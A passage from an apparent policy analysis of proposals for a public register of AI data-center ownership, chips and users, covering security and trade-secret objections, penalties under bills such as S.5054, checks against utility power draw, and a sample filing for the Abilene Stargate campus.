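Companies and security officials may worry that a public register would help saboteurs choose targets. Congress has also noticed this danger, and the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026) would require a strategy for defending data centers against intruders.

The locations of the largest sites, though, are already public. Epoch AI has mapped many of them, and OpenAI and Oracle advertise the Abilene campus. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning which LLC holds the deed. The objection is stronger for smaller sites that nobody has mapped, because the register would reveal more about them.

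An ownership rule doesn't need technical details about a site's backup systems, which are much more sensitive than names. S.5054 would publish each site's backup capacity and fuel storage, which would be useful to someone planning to cut the power. The EU collects similar information about redundancy, meaning how many spare power and cooling systems a site has, but keeps it confidential for individual sites.

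Espionage is a better reason for keeping some entries private. Knowing which building holds a model, and which companies' staff can enter it, would help a spy steal the model. The public register could therefore list the users of a campus without linking them to specific buildings, and only after a delay, perhaps a year. The regulator would get the full version immediately. Chip owners could keep the serial numbers themselves and have them ready for inspectors, so that anyone who hacked the register wouldn't get a complete inventory of the country's AI chips.

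A disclosure rule needs an exemption for government work, but S.5054 shows how easily such an exemption can become too broad. The bill reasonably exempts data centers that only the federal government uses. It also creates a "dual-use" category for sites that serve both the government and others, which would have to report only what the White House budget office required. A single federal customer seems to be enough to make a site dual-use. Since the big cloud companies all sell to the government, many of the most important sites could qualify. Exempting only the government's share of the chips would be safer.

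Trade secrets mostly concern customers and quantities. A compute provider doesn't want rivals to know who its biggest customers are or when their contracts end, and the delay on user names would help protect that information. The public version could give chip counts as a range. Outsiders can often already estimate a site's capacity to within a factor of two, so a published range of that width wouldn't tell rivals much.

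Cost is the weakest objection. If a filing took 333 hours, the average under BIS's 2024 estimate, and each hour cost $150, a company would spend about $50,000 a year. By comparison, the 18,000 H100s at the smallest covered site would cost about $540 million at $30,000 each.

### Checking the filings and punishing false ones

A data center's filing is easier to check than a shell company's because the site uses so much power. If a company reports 10,000 H100s, the chips should need about 14 megawatts. If the utility is delivering 30 megawatts, the regulator can ask what the other 16 are for.

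A useful provision of S.5054 would let federal agencies, or a state that runs its own program, ask electric and water utilities about anything the operator has to report. A stronger version would forbid utilities from supplying more than 25 megawatts to a data center that has no filing number. Sites that generate their own power, as xAI's Memphis site partly did with gas turbines, could avoid this requirement, so the agencies that issue air permits would need to ask for the number too.

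Checking who uses the chips is harder. The regulator could audit the compute provider's bills and inspect a random sample of sites. Even so, a company that reports its power honestly but lies about its customer might go undetected for a long time.

The penalties in the bills look large but aren't. At $2 per chip per hour, 18,000 H100s bring in about $864,000 a day:

| Penalty | Share of daily revenue at an 18,000-chip site | Share at Abilene (1.02 million H100-equivalents) |
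|---|---|---|
| S.4213: $20,000 a day | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| S.5054, negligence: up to $50,000 a day | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| S.5054, knowing violation: up to $100,000 a day | 11.6% | 0.2% |

A company determined to hide a customer could simply pay these fines. Fines would work better if they rose with the size of the site, and a company that deliberately lies about the site's owner or user should risk losing the site's power supply or future chip deliveries. The law also has to name an enforcer. H.R. 8488 names the Federal Trade Commission, but King & Spalding notes that S.5054 doesn't identify which federal agency would collect its fines.

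### A sample filing

A filing for the eight Stargate buildings at Abilene might look like this. The entries come from public records and outside estimates, and the companies would replace the estimates with exact figures.

| Field | Entry | Who sees it | KYC | Verification | Local accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Abilene, Texas; eight buildings | Public | | Yes | Yes |
| Landowner | Lancium | Public | | | Yes |
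| Building owners | Abilene DC 1, LLC; Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC; any others | Public | | | Yes |
| Parents of the building owners | Probably Crusoe and funds run by Blue Owl | Public | | | Yes |
| Client, if the filer is acting for someone else | None known | Public after the land purchase | Yes | | Yes |
| Tenant | Oracle | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power of the computing equipment | About 824 megawatts | Public | | Yes | Yes |
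| Chip owner and its parent | Oracle | Public | Yes | Yes | |
| Individuals who own 25% or more of the chip owner | Names, if any | Regulator | Yes | | |
| Number and type of chips | About 1.02 million H100-equivalents | Regulator; range for the public | | Yes | |
| Building operator | Probably Crusoe | Public | | | Yes |
| Compute provider | Oracle | Public | Yes | Yes | |
| Large users | OpenAI | Regulator at once; public after a year | Yes | Yes | |
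| Date of last change | Date and signature for each layer | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The disclosure fields that help residents are mostly about the land and the building, while those that help with KYC and verification are mostly about the chips and their users. A rule that covered only the land and the building would satisfy many of the people who now complain about secrecy, but it would leave out chip users such as OpenAI.

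From the KYC fields, a regulator would learn that Oracle should have a file on OpenAI. If Oracle started running chips that a customer had supplied, the entry for the chip owner would change, and the regulator would learn of the switch, which outsiders currently can't detect.

The form has no field for training runs because the chip owner usually can't see them. The 2024 proposal made the developer responsible for reporting them, and a regulator would need the same kind of report from OpenAI to connect these eight buildings to a particular model. Microsoft's two buildings next door would need a separate filing.
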